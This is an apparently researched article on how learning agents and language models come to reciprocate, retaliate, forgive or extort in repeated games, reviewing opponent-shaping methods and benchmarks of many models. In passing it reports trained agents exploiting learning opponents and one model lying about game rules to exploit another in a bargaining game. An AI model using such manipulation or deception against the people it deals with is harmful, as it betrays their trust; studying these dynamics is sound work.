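Always cooperating does worst because the learner learns that it scores higher by defecting. Tit-for-tat and extortion both lead the learner to cooperate, but a player using extortion keeps most of the gain.

### Why two simple learners stop cooperating

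Standard reinforcement learning treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Suppose two players learn this way and both start by choosing at random. Defecting earns each of them 3 points a round on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so both learn to defect more often.

If the opponent cooperates with probability q, a player who cooperates scores 1 + q fewer points in the current round than one who defects. The player can recover those points only if cooperating makes the opponent more likely to cooperate in the next round. Let r be the increase in that probability for an opponent that responds only to the previous move. The opponent's cooperation in the next round adds 3 points to the player's score if the player also cooperates then, and 4 if the player defects. In a long game, cooperating therefore raises the player's total score only if 3r or 4r, respectively, exceeds 1 + q.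 When q is 0.5, r must be above 0.375 even in the more favourable case, where the player defects in the next round.

A random opponent has an r of zero. Neither learner has an incentive to become more responsive either, because the benefit of responding comes from what the opponent would learn, and a learner that treats its opponent as fixed doesn't account for that benefit. Once both players always defect, an occasional C earns 0 instead of 1, so further learning keeps them defecting.

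Language models don't start at random, and their earlier training might keep them from learning to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models played ten-round games with the usual payoffs and moves named A and B. Training then made a move more likely if the player that chose it went on to earn more than in comparable games. All the models began above 1 point a round, the score for mutual defection, and all drifted down towards it. Playing against a learning opponent is therefore not enough to produce reciprocity, and in these experiments it removed cooperation that the models started with.

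### Choosing moves for what the opponent will learn

Opponent shaping means choosing one's play for its effect on what a learning opponent will learn. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and co-authors introduced an early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Let V₁(a, b) be player 1's expected payoff when the two players follow policies a and b, and V₂(a, b) player 2's. An ordinary learner adjusts a to raise V₁(a, b). LOLA instead adjusts a to raise

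V₁(a, b + Δb), where Δb = η × ∂V₂/∂b.

Here Δb is the step player 2 is about to take towards a higher payoff for itself, and η is the size of that step. For small steps, this is roughly

V₁(a, b) + η × (∂V₁/∂b) × (∂V₂/∂b).

The added term is positive when the change that helps player 2 also helps player 1. Player 1 can't choose b, but its own policy determines which changes help player 2.

The simple learner above shows how this can change player 1's choice. When the learner cooperates half the time, always defect earns 3 points a round against it and tit-for-tat earns 2.25, so an ordinary learner in player 1's place would choose always defect. But the opponent's next learning step lowers its cooperation against always defect and raises it against tit-for-tat, so the added term is −4η for always defect and +4η for tit-for-tat. LOLA therefore chooses tit-for-tat once η is above about 0.09.

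Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, note that LOLA players learned tit-for-tat when they trained against each other. They also list LOLA's drawbacks: it assumes knowledge of the opponent's learning rule, needs derivatives that are hard to estimate, and considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

Later methods treat the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. If a₁, b₁ are the policies in the first game and a₂, b₂ those in the second, the shaper maximises

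V₁(a₁, b₁) + V₁(a₂, b₂) + … + V₁(a_M, b_M),

while the opponent updates b by its own method after each game. The shaper can now give up points in early games if this teaches the opponent something that pays later. It doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule, because it can find out by trial and error how opponents change. The cost is that it has to play through many games before it gets a single lesson of its own.

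### A language model that shapes its opponent

Garcia Segura and colleagues applied this idea to gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google. The model answered with a single token, such as C or D, and had no room to reason in writing. One copy was an ordinary learner and the other a shaper. Training had two levels:

- An episode was a game of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after every episode, using only that episode's results.
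- A trial was five episodes in a row. The shaper updated only after the whole trial, towards a higher total over all 100 rounds.

The ordinary learner's prompt described the game and the previous round. The shaper's prompt also included how often each outcome had occurred since the trial began, so the shaper could detect changes in the opponent's play from one episode to the next.

The experiments used four standard games and one altered version of the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, but both lose heavily if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, both players get the highest payoff if they both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer. The table gives average points per round after training.

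| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma (T = 4) | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's R raised from 3 to 6 | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up exploiting its opponent rather than reciprocating. The gap of 3.86 points between the players is possible only if, in at least 96% of rounds, the shaper defected while the opponent cooperated. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly.

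The opponent, an ordinary learner, earned a tenth of what it could have earned by always defecting. This is worse for the opponent than Press and Dyson's extortion, which leaves it better off cooperating. The learner evidently failed to learn the simple strategy of always defecting, possibly because a player that almost always cooperates collects few examples showing that defecting earns more.

The longer record alone did not produce the advantage. When two ordinary learners played the prisoner's dilemma and one of them saw counts of all earlier outcomes in the current episode, both still ended at 1.00. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, earning between 3.95 and 3.99. But Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each opponent and adjusted some training settings each time, so the results don't show that a single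 shaper could exploit all three.

Both players gained in the last two games in the table, where the shaper had little or no reason to exploit its opponent. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hare, but the shaper led its opponent to stag, the best outcome for both. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got 6 points for mutual cooperation and only 4 for exploiting a cooperator. The opponent still had the original dilemma's payoffs but learned to cooperate, so the shaper must have given it a reason to.

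Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper for the two players' total points. With the game's payoffs, punishing a defection lowers that total within a single round, so the shaper's best move was to cooperate whatever the opponent did, and the opponent's best reply was to defect.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Extortion only works against an opponent that gives in, and another extortioner may not. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, first with memory-1 players whose payoffs they could calculate exactly. Players that took their opponents' learning into account learned to extort ordinary learners. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both moved towards cooperation.

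A group made up only of learning-aware players couldn't escape mutual defection, because none of them could observe another player learning, and so none could find out that reciprocity changes what others do. When the group also included ordinary learners, the learning-aware players learned to cooperate. They first moved away from constant defection because extorting the ordinary learners was worthwhile, and then moved towards cooperation when they met other extortioners.

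This arrangement requires someone to decide in advance which players are ordinary learners and which are shapers. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed that division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their players could use a game's history to adapt during that game, without any change to their trained parameters. Large language models also do this, called in-context learning, when they pick up a pattern from a prompt. The same player can then be an ordinary learner within a game and a shaper across games.

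The games lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 2 for exploiting, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Weis and colleagues built up the explanation in stages:

1. They trained a player only against scripted memory-1 opponents, drawing each opponent's five probabilities at random. The player didn't know which opponent it had, so it learned to work this out from the first rounds and then play the best response.
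2. They froze that player and trained a new one against it. The frozen player adapted to whatever its opponent seemed to be doing, and the new one learned to steer this adaptation. It extorted the frozen player, taking the larger share of the points.
3. They took two players that had learned extortion in this way and trained them against each other. Within a game, each one's pressure made the other cooperate more. Training then reinforced this, and cooperation rose from game to game.
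4. They combined everything in one pool. Each learning player spent half its games against another learning player and half against random scripts, with no labels to tell them apart. The players learned to cooperate with each other.

The second stage didn't always bring the extortioner more than mutual cooperation would have. With the main training method, in which a player predicts how a game will continue and favours moves that lead to higher payoffs, the extortioner earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point from mutual cooperation. With a more standard reinforcement learning method, it earned about 1.25.

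Weis and colleagues tested this explanation with two ablations, which are repeats of the experiment with one element removed. In one, they told each player at the start what it was facing, including a script's exact probabilities, so it had no need to work this out from play. In the other, they removed the random scripts, so players didn't meet varied opponents and had no reason to learn to tell them apart. Both ended in mutual defection. A player that doesn't infer its opponent's type from play doesn't adapt in the way that lets another player shape it.

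The first ablation is more convincing because the opponents stayed the same and only the information changed. In the second, the main method also lost its initial training on games between random scripts, so two things changed. The standard method never had this initial training and also ended in defection, which suggests that the missing opponents were the cause. The third stage was less reliable with the standard method. Depending on the random starting point, some pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation and later fell back to defection.

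These players were small recurrent networks, not language models. Each read the game one round at a time and kept a running memory of 128 numbers. They received only moves, outcomes and payoffs and had never read about tit-for-tat, so they couldn't have been recalling a familiar game, which is hard to rule out with language models. Weis and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could carry over to large models, which learn in context and train on many different tasks, but they didn't test this. Most of a language model's training examples also aren't repeated games in which it earns a payoff, and the ablations suggest that the kind of opponent matters a great deal.

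### Teaching language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues did train language models to reciprocate. They used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that changes how much credit each move receives. A move's advantage, A, is how much better things turned out for a player after that move than they did on average. Ordinary training credits player 1's move in round t with A₁(t). Advantage Alignment credits it with

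A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …],

where β sets the strength of the added term and γ, a number below 1, gives more weight to recent rounds.

The sum in square brackets measures how well player 1 has been doing. If the opponent has just exploited player 1, the sum is negative. A defection that hurts the opponent makes A₂(t) negative too, so the product is positive and training makes that defection more likely. If player 1 has been doing well, the sum is positive, and the added term favours moves that help the opponent. The formula is derived from the assumption that opponents tend to choose moves with higher long-run payoffs, but it comes close to building in a rule of repaying good with good and bad with bad. Reciprocity is therefore less surprising here than in Weis and colleagues' players, which trained only on their own payoffs.

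The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, trained against its current self and stored earlier versions. In a comparison with three runs per condition, it averaged 2.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, close to the 3 points of full cooperation. With β set to zero, it averaged 1.0. All games lasted ten rounds. Two players who cooperated for nine rounds and both defected in the tenth would average 2.8, so there can't have been many defections at the end. The formula may be part of the reason, because it still credits helping a good partner in the last round, when helping can no longer teach the partner anything.

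Piche and colleagues then tested the trained model against opponents it hadn't trained with. It cooperated with a script that always cooperates, and against one that always defects, it lost the first round and then defected. Grim trigger would do the same against both scripts, so the evidence that the model forgives comes from a sample game in which it defected once after a defection and then returned to cooperation. An untrained Qwen model instructed to play tit-for-tat did about as well in this game, so the training achieved little here beyond what a prompt could.

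The advantage over prompting appeared in two bargaining games, where defection is harder to recognise. In one, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, depending on their private hands of rock, paper or scissors. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Each averages 50 points a round if both are honest and the coins always go to the player who values them more, but only 27.5 if both always ask for everything.

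Piche and colleagues also used this game to test their trained model against new learners, the hardest kind of unseen opponent because they can search for weaknesses. They froze the model and trained a fresh copy of Qwen against it to maximise only the copy's own payoff. The copy learned to cooperate. Another copy, trained the same way against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. The smaller model had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on this game, while GPT-OSS-120B had not and was running with low reasoning effort. Still, the result shows that a fixed reciprocal policy can lead a self-interested learner to cooperate, as the theory predicts. Piche and colleagues did not report this test for the prisoner's dilemma.

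The training was also unreliable. Two of eight runs in each bargaining game ended in greedy play, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. With the same settings, all three runs of another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down in Trust-and-Split and began producing malformed outputs.

Other researchers have put the desired behaviour into the reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with moral rewards, some based on actions and others on their consequences. According to the abstract, such training can also make a model unlearn a strategy it had developed. *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents*, a workshop paper on the same approach, found that some of the moral strategies carried over to several other matrix games. This is useful evidence of transfer, but those games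 also have two moves and a payoff table, so they are similar to the training game. They also test transfer to new payoffs more than to new opponents.

A model card on the website of FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models, gives an example of such a reward. The reward combines the game's points with a penalty for defecting after the opponent cooperated. Defecting after the opponent defected is not penalized and earns more points than cooperating, so the best policy is tit-for-tat if the penalty is large enough. Gemma 2 2B learned this policy. Mistral 7B, given the same training, learned to cooperate almost unconditionally, with probabilities of 0.94, 1, 1 and 1 after CC, CD, DC and DD.

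The card is undated and describes no independent check. The model trained against a tit-for-tat script, and each game was a single move after an invented history, so the model could not have learned how reciprocity influences later play. If the card is accurate, a language model can acquire perfect tit-for-tat without training against an opponent that learns. Finding tit-for-tat in a model is therefore weak evidence about how the model acquired it. The Mistral result also shows that two models can learn different behavior from the same reward.

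Mistral's policy is easy to exploit, since a defector would earn 5 points from it in nearly every round. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that moral constraints can encourage cooperation but may make models more vulnerable to self-interested players. When Piche and colleagues rewarded models in Trust-and-Split for the two players' total points, the models averaged 49.9 points with each other but only 17.5 against greedy players, who got 50.6.

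### Whether the same training teaches extortion

A critic can object that training against learners rewards a player for influencing them, and that reciprocity is only one way to do so. Against the simple learner in the first table, extortion earns more than tit-for-tat. A shaper that meets only such learners should therefore learn to extort them, as Meulemans and colleagues' players did, or to exploit them outright, as Garcia Segura and colleagues' model did.

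Even LOLA, the method known for producing tit-for-tat, can produce uncooperative policies. Meulemans and colleagues varied how many of the opponent's future learning steps it took into account. Two LOLA players cooperated when this number was small but scored poorly against each other when it was large, and one of the resulting policies extorted a new ordinary learner. They explain that LOLA simulates an ordinary learner that starts from the other player's current policy. After a few simulated steps, this learner still resembles another shaper, which is hard to extort, but after many steps it has become easy to extort.

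One reply is that extortion can still leave its target better off. The learner in the first table, for example, earns more from the extortioner than it would from mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues found something similar in a game where two players gather apples and share the work of cleaning a river. Their shapers left most of the cleaning to ordinary learners, but the learners still earned more than they did alongside players trained by other methods. Whether the target benefits, however, depends on whether it can protect itself. Garcia Segura and colleagues' learner got 0.10 points, far less than it would have from mutual defection. In Meulemans and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, shapers taught ordinary learners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end of the series of games.

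The trained Qwen model also exploited its opponent to some extent. In the second bargaining game, where players divide several kinds of items without talking, it averaged 134 points against a script that always cooperates, and the script averaged 102.7. The two greedy runs account for much of this gap. Assuming they played exactly like a script that always asks for everything, the other six runs averaged about 131 points and the cooperative script about 114. That gap is much smaller than the 141.7 to 68.3 for a fully greedy player, but it still favours the trained model.

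An opponent that always cooperates is a good test for extortion, because an extortioner can outscore it only by sometimes defecting after mutual cooperation. None of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested ever defected after mutual cooperation under the baseline prompt, so they had not learned this kind of extortion in training.

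## What models do after an opponent defects

Most tested models retaliate in the round after an opponent defects. They differ more in how long they keep defecting and in whether the opponent's earlier cooperation affects their response. The training view predicts short punishments, the strategy view predicts consistent ones, and the prompt view predicts that their length will change with the prompt's wording or layout.

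### An opponent that defects once

The earliest tests used models now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Elif Akata and colleagues had OpenAI models play against a script that defects in round one and cooperates in the other nine. The version published in 2025 added Claude 2 and Llama 2. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt gave the number of rounds. The table shows the number of rounds, out of ten, in which each model defected against three scripts, with two known rules for comparison.

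| Player | Against always cooperate | Against one defection | Against always defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 9 |

GPT-4 matches grim trigger in all three games, never cooperating again after a single defection. The model text-davinci-003 looks like tit-for-tat in the middle column, but it also defected nine times against an opponent that never defected, so its one defection in that column is poor evidence of forgiveness.

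GPT-4 earned 90 points against the script that defects only in round one, compared with 74 for tit-for-tat, so it may have been exploiting the script's unconditional cooperation in later rounds rather than punishing the defection. When told in advance what the script would do, it defected in all ten rounds. Without that information, it cooperated throughout with the opponent that always cooperates and earned 80 points when it could have earned 100. Since it didn't look for exploitable opponents by itself, the defection in round one probably ended its cooperation with the script.

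Alternatively, GPT-4 may have mostly repeated its own last move. Grim trigger does the same unless it has just been exploited. By round five, the prompt already listed three defections in a row by GPT-4, and a model that tends to continue such runs would have made the same moves.

When one sentence was added to the prompt saying that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 cooperated again from round three, as tit-for-tat would. The researchers also made superficial changes to the order of the options, the letters that stood for them and the currency of the payoffs. Mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10% of rounds in all but two combinations, both of which used coins as the currency. These results favour the strategy view for GPT-4, because its play changed little under most changes of wording but did change when the prompt included a fact that gives a player a reason to forgive.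 The unending punishment under the ordinary prompt is harder to reconcile with the training view.

### Random opponents over 100 rounds

When an opponent defects in the first round, the player knows nothing else about it. *Nicer Than Humans*, by Nicoló Fontana and co-authors, tests how models respond when defections are scattered through a long game. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and the researchers repeated each game 100 times. The prompt included the last ten rounds.

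Llama 3 was the strictest model. It cooperated almost always with an opponent that never defected, but in fewer than 30% of rounds with any opponent that sometimes defected. By comparison, a player that defects whenever its opponent has defected in the last ten rounds would still cooperate in about 38% of rounds against an opponent that defects one time in ten, because many stretches of ten rounds contain no defection.

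Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tolerated occasional defections. When the opponent defected in less than about 30% of rounds, always cooperate fitted their play better than any other standard strategy. When the opponent defected more often, grim trigger fitted best. Tit-for-tat would have cooperated at the same rate as the opponent, but Llama 2 hardly cooperated until the opponent cooperated in more than 40% of rounds, and its cooperation rate rose steeply when the opponent's was between 60% and 70%. GPT-3.5's rate changed more gradually. This pattern looks like a response to the opponent's recent record, although some rules that depend only on the last round can produce a similar curve.

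Fontana and colleagues also measured forgiveness with a score that falls each time an opponent returns to cooperation after defecting and the player keeps defecting. This is more useful than the share of defections that a player follows with cooperation. Tit-for-tat is forgiving, quick to retaliate and unlikely to defect first. With forgiveness measured this way, no model had all three traits at any level of opponent hostility.

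Llama 2 provides the best evidence that how long a model retaliates depends on how much of the game its prompt shows. Against an opponent that always defects, it switched to defection within about ten rounds. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. When the prompt showed the whole game, it soon began to cooperate again, and from round 50 it cooperated fully, even though the opponent had never cooperated. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 didn't show this effect.

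### Twenty-five models after cooperation and after defection

Affonso measured the immediate response to a defection in far more models. His 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma include both common and less common strategies. Among the less common ones, suspicious and reverse tit-for-tat both open with a defection, but reverse tit-for-tat then does the opposite of the other player's last move. Gradual retaliates with longer and longer runs of defection. The table gives the percentage of moves on which each of nine of the 25 models cooperated, after the opponent cooperated and after it defected.

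| Model | After C | After D | Opponent's defections counted | Affonso's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 179 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 1,875 | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 181 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 195 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | 1,726 | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 248 | Strict reciprocator |
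| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 1,208 | Moderate reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | 1,957 | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2,359 | Unconditional defector |

All but one of the 25 models cooperated more often after cooperation than after defection, and 20 of them cooperated after fewer than 10% of defections. But a low cooperation rate after defection isn't enough to show retaliation. GPT-5 Nano defected after 99% of its opponents' defections, but it also defected after 98% of their cooperative moves, so the opponent's choice made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate was 88 percentage points higher after cooperation than after defection.

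Reasoning before each move had no consistent effect on forgiveness. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash forgave slightly less often with reasoning turned on. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, forgave 22.8% of defections, while its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek V3, forgave 8.8%.

Llama 3.3 was the only one of the 25 models that cooperated more after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated. Affonso points out that no known strategy behaves this way and that an opponent could exploit it. However, his figures pool ten games. If Llama cooperated more in the games where its opponents cooperated less, the pooled figures could show this reversal even if Llama never cooperated more after a defection within any single game. Its cooperation rate varied little between matches, with a standard deviation of 10 points compared with 34 for Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that its opponents'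 moves had little effect on its choices.

In Pal and colleagues' baseline test, the same model nearly always cooperated after its opponent cooperated. Under the other prompt, it cooperated only 14% of the time. A model with one settled strategy shouldn't vary this much between prompts, even allowing for the different games.

### Whether a grudge-holder plays grim trigger

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, which suggests that they never forgive, but a perfect tit-for-tat player would get the same label. He also applies the label inconsistently. GPT-4.1 cooperated after 72.2% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 1.5% of their defections, which meets his definition of a grudge-holder, but he calls it a strict reciprocator.

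The difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 comes from very few moves. Both are among the nine expensive models that played each script only once per game. Gemini cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections, and Claude after about 8 of 179. The 95% intervals from these counts are 1.2% to 6.3% for Gemini and 2.3% to 8.6% for Claude, but the true uncertainty is larger because moves within a match aren't independent.

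Gemini 3 Pro also defected in every final round, and that round accounts for one in nine of its responses. If its opponents' defections were spread evenly over the match, leaving out the final round would raise its forgiveness rate from 2.8% to about 3.1%, which is above the 3% limit for a grudge-holder.

The percentage after C is more useful for this question, because it includes the moves that follow an opponent's return to cooperation, where the two rules differ. Suppose a player meets each of the 13 scripts once in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and the scripts whose first move Affonso doesn't specify open with C. The two rules would then cooperate after these shares of the opponent's cooperative moves:

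| Rule | Plays its rule throughout | Always defects in round ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | about 90% |
| Grim trigger | about 80% | about 71% |

Gemini 3 Pro's 77.5% is closer to grim trigger in the right-hand column, and Claude Opus 4.6's 92.8% is closer to tit-for-tat in the left-hand column. The label may therefore be right for Gemini 3 Pro, although not for the reason Affonso gives. The estimate is rough because his percentages include games other than the prisoner's dilemma, and because Gemini opened with a defection in 13% of matches, which lowers its score whatever rule it followed afterwards. The match against suspicious tit-for-tat would settle the question more directly, because over ten rounds a tit-for-tat player cooperates five times against that opponent and a grim trigger player only once.

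### Generous and extortionate opponents

The scripts so far either ignore the model's moves or follow simple rules. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, used opponents that respond with probabilities. Five small open-weight models played 30-round games against two extortionate and two generous strategies, with 50 games against each. The extortionate ones open with D and never cooperate after the model defects. The generous ones open with C and sometimes cooperate even after a defection. The probabilities in the paper imply these long-run averages for a player that always makes the same move:

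| Opponent | Points for always cooperating | Points for always defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong extortion | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| Mild extortion | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| Mild generosity | 3.00 | 1.57 |
| Strong generosity | 3.00 | 2.23 |

Cooperating earns more against all four opponents. Jung and colleagues measured how much more often each model cooperated with the generous opponents than with the extortionate ones. They also measured how much less often it cooperated after being exploited (CD) than after mutual cooperation (CC). For Qwen and Llama, they tested an additional prompt with a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total.

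| Model | Generous minus extortionate | CC minus CD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | +53 points | +93 points |
| Qwen3 8B with reminder | +80 | +91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | +33 | +47 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | +2 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +7 | +14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 | −28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reminder | −10 | −18 |

Jung and colleagues interpret a difference near zero in the first column as a sign of passive compliance or of defecting against everyone. A player that understands the payoffs could also produce this result, because it would cooperate with all four opponents until close to the end. Passive compliance does seem to describe Llama, which cooperated more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

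Qwen's retaliation against extortionate opponents lowered its score. These games ended up close to mutual defection, which earns 1 point a round, when cooperating would have earned 1.91 or 2.54. The extortionate scripts never change, so refusing to cooperate could not win better terms, as it might against an opponent that adapts. A model trained against learning opponents might well refuse anyway, since refusal would work against many of them. A model that copies its opponent's moves might also refuse.

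The reasoning that Jung and colleagues quote from Qwen doesn't support the training explanation. Qwen let p be the chance that the opponent cooperates, calculated that cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, and defected because 4p + 1 is always larger. This assumes that Qwen's move doesn't affect the opponent's next move. The same reasoning would justify defecting after mutual cooperation, but Qwen must have cooperated at least 93% of the time in that case, because the drop was 93 points. The quoted calculations therefore can't explain most of Qwen's cooperative moves.

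The reminder kept Qwen's cooperation with generous opponents high to the end but barely changed its reaction to exploitation. Pal and colleagues similarly found that adding sentences about fairness affected cooperation more than retaliation. Jung and colleagues report no improvement for Llama, but they compare its results with the average of two models. Compared with Llama's own earlier results, both differences are slightly closer to zero.

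### What the model believes about its opponent

The best response to a defection depends on the kind of opponent. Chaipat Tirapongprasert, Rajarshi Das and Parijat Dube studied this in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, using a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before each move. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five scripted opponents. The prompt described the opponent as fixed, showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance of another round.

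The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it, in two multiple-choice questions, which of the five scripts it was facing and which move to play. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. The table compares the results before any reasoning with those after all of it. The second pair of columns gives the average probability of defecting.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Defection, before | Defection, after |
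| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 29% | 65% |

Against the opponent that always cooperates, a longer record of cooperation made the model more likely to defect. The average probability it assigned to the correct script rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 1.0 in the last ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.98. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23. Defecting is the best response to such an opponent, but it is the opposite of reciprocity. The word "fixed" in the prompt may have encouraged defection, because a fixed opponent won't change its rule when exploited. By contrast, Affonso reports that the larger Claude models cooperated fully with the same kind of script.

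The model's belief about its opponent seems to have contributed to its decision. When the model failed to recognise the unconditional cooperator in early rounds, it tended to cooperate. Within a round, changes in its belief predicted later changes in its move better than the reverse. Removing a sentence from the reasoning also changed what the model was likely to write next. This is better evidence that the text matters than the agreement between reasons and moves in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, but Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't change a belief and check whether the move changed with it. Reasoning also made defection much more likely against every opponent in the table, including random ones that the model rarely identified, so part of the effect doesn't depend on the belief being right.

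Tit-for-tat is the only opponent in the table against which defecting was a mistake. The model's own defections led tit-for-tat to defect in return, and as mutual defections filled the ten visible rounds, the model increasingly mistook it for an opponent that always defects. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. In one round, the model first considered that the opponent might be playing tit-for-tat, then began to suspect it of trying to exploit the model and defected, although the opponent was retaliating for the model's own defections.

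These results fit a version of the strategy view in which the model's response depends on its estimate of the opponent's type. They don't fit a single rule such as tit-for-tat, and they don't suggest that training rewarded stable reciprocity. However, the results come from one fairly small model.

### A defection after long cooperation

An opponent's record of cooperation should affect how a player interprets a defection. If the opponent has cooperated for 20 rounds, it can't be a player that always defects, so the defection is either a mistake or an attempt to exploit the other player's trust. A mistake is more likely in the middle of a long game, and exploitation is more likely near a known end.

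Experiments so far have rarely tested how models respond when an opponent defects after a run of cooperation. Akata and colleagues' script defects in the first round. Of Affonso's 13 scripts, only the random player can cooperate with a cooperative model for several rounds and then defect, and the chance that it cooperates in the first four rounds and defects in the fifth is 1 in 32. The low forgiveness scores of the larger models he tested therefore come mainly from games against hostile opponents, and may not show how those models would treat a trusted partner who defects.

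In one of Affonso's illustrations, both players cooperate for four rounds, and the opponent then defects twice while the model keeps cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 responds by cooperating again. Affonso presents this reply as representative, but Claude cooperated after only 4.5% of defections overall. The pooled scores don't show whether the reply is unusual for Claude or whether Claude is much more patient with an opponent that has cooperated before.

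Pal and colleagues tested this more directly, though their prompts included only two earlier rounds. Llama 3.3 usually forgave an opponent that exploited it after mutual cooperation, but rarely one that exploited it in the first round. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't make this distinction. Among the older models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tolerated opponents that defected only occasionally, while Llama 3 did not.

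A player can also learn how an opponent behaved in games with others. Jung and colleagues showed models a stranger's last few moves and a public score from −5 to +5, then had them play a single round. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with strangers who scored at least +3 than with those who scored −3 or lower. For the other two models, the difference was 37 percentage points.

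In a single round, the stranger's record gives a player that only maximises points no reason to cooperate. It might still cooperate to protect its own reputation, so Jung and colleagues told the models that their choice would be public in half the trials and anonymous in the other half. Making the choice public raised cooperation by 12 percentage points for the reasoning models and 4 for the others, much less than the stranger's score did. The models seem to have rewarded good behaviour towards others even when they had little to gain. They may have learned this norm from human text, or treated the score as a cue for what to do.

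### Excuses and the return to cooperation

The players in these games can't talk to each other, so an opponent can't apologise. In the closest test, Akata and colleagues added a sentence about mistakes to the prompt, and GPT-4 then forgave the opponent. But the prompt gave that information as a fact about the game. A model would have reason to trust an opponent's apology less, because an opponent that means to defect again could also claim to have made a mistake. A fairer test would have the opponent send the same apology in every game, then cooperate in some games and defect again in others.

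An opponent can also make amends by cooperating again and accepting one round of retaliation. The training view predicts that the player will then return to cooperation. Among the models that Pal and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4 fits this prediction best. When it could see the previous two rounds, it resumed cooperation after defecting only if its defection had been retaliation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never resumed cooperation after defecting against a cooperator, so an opponent would learn from them that making amends is useless.

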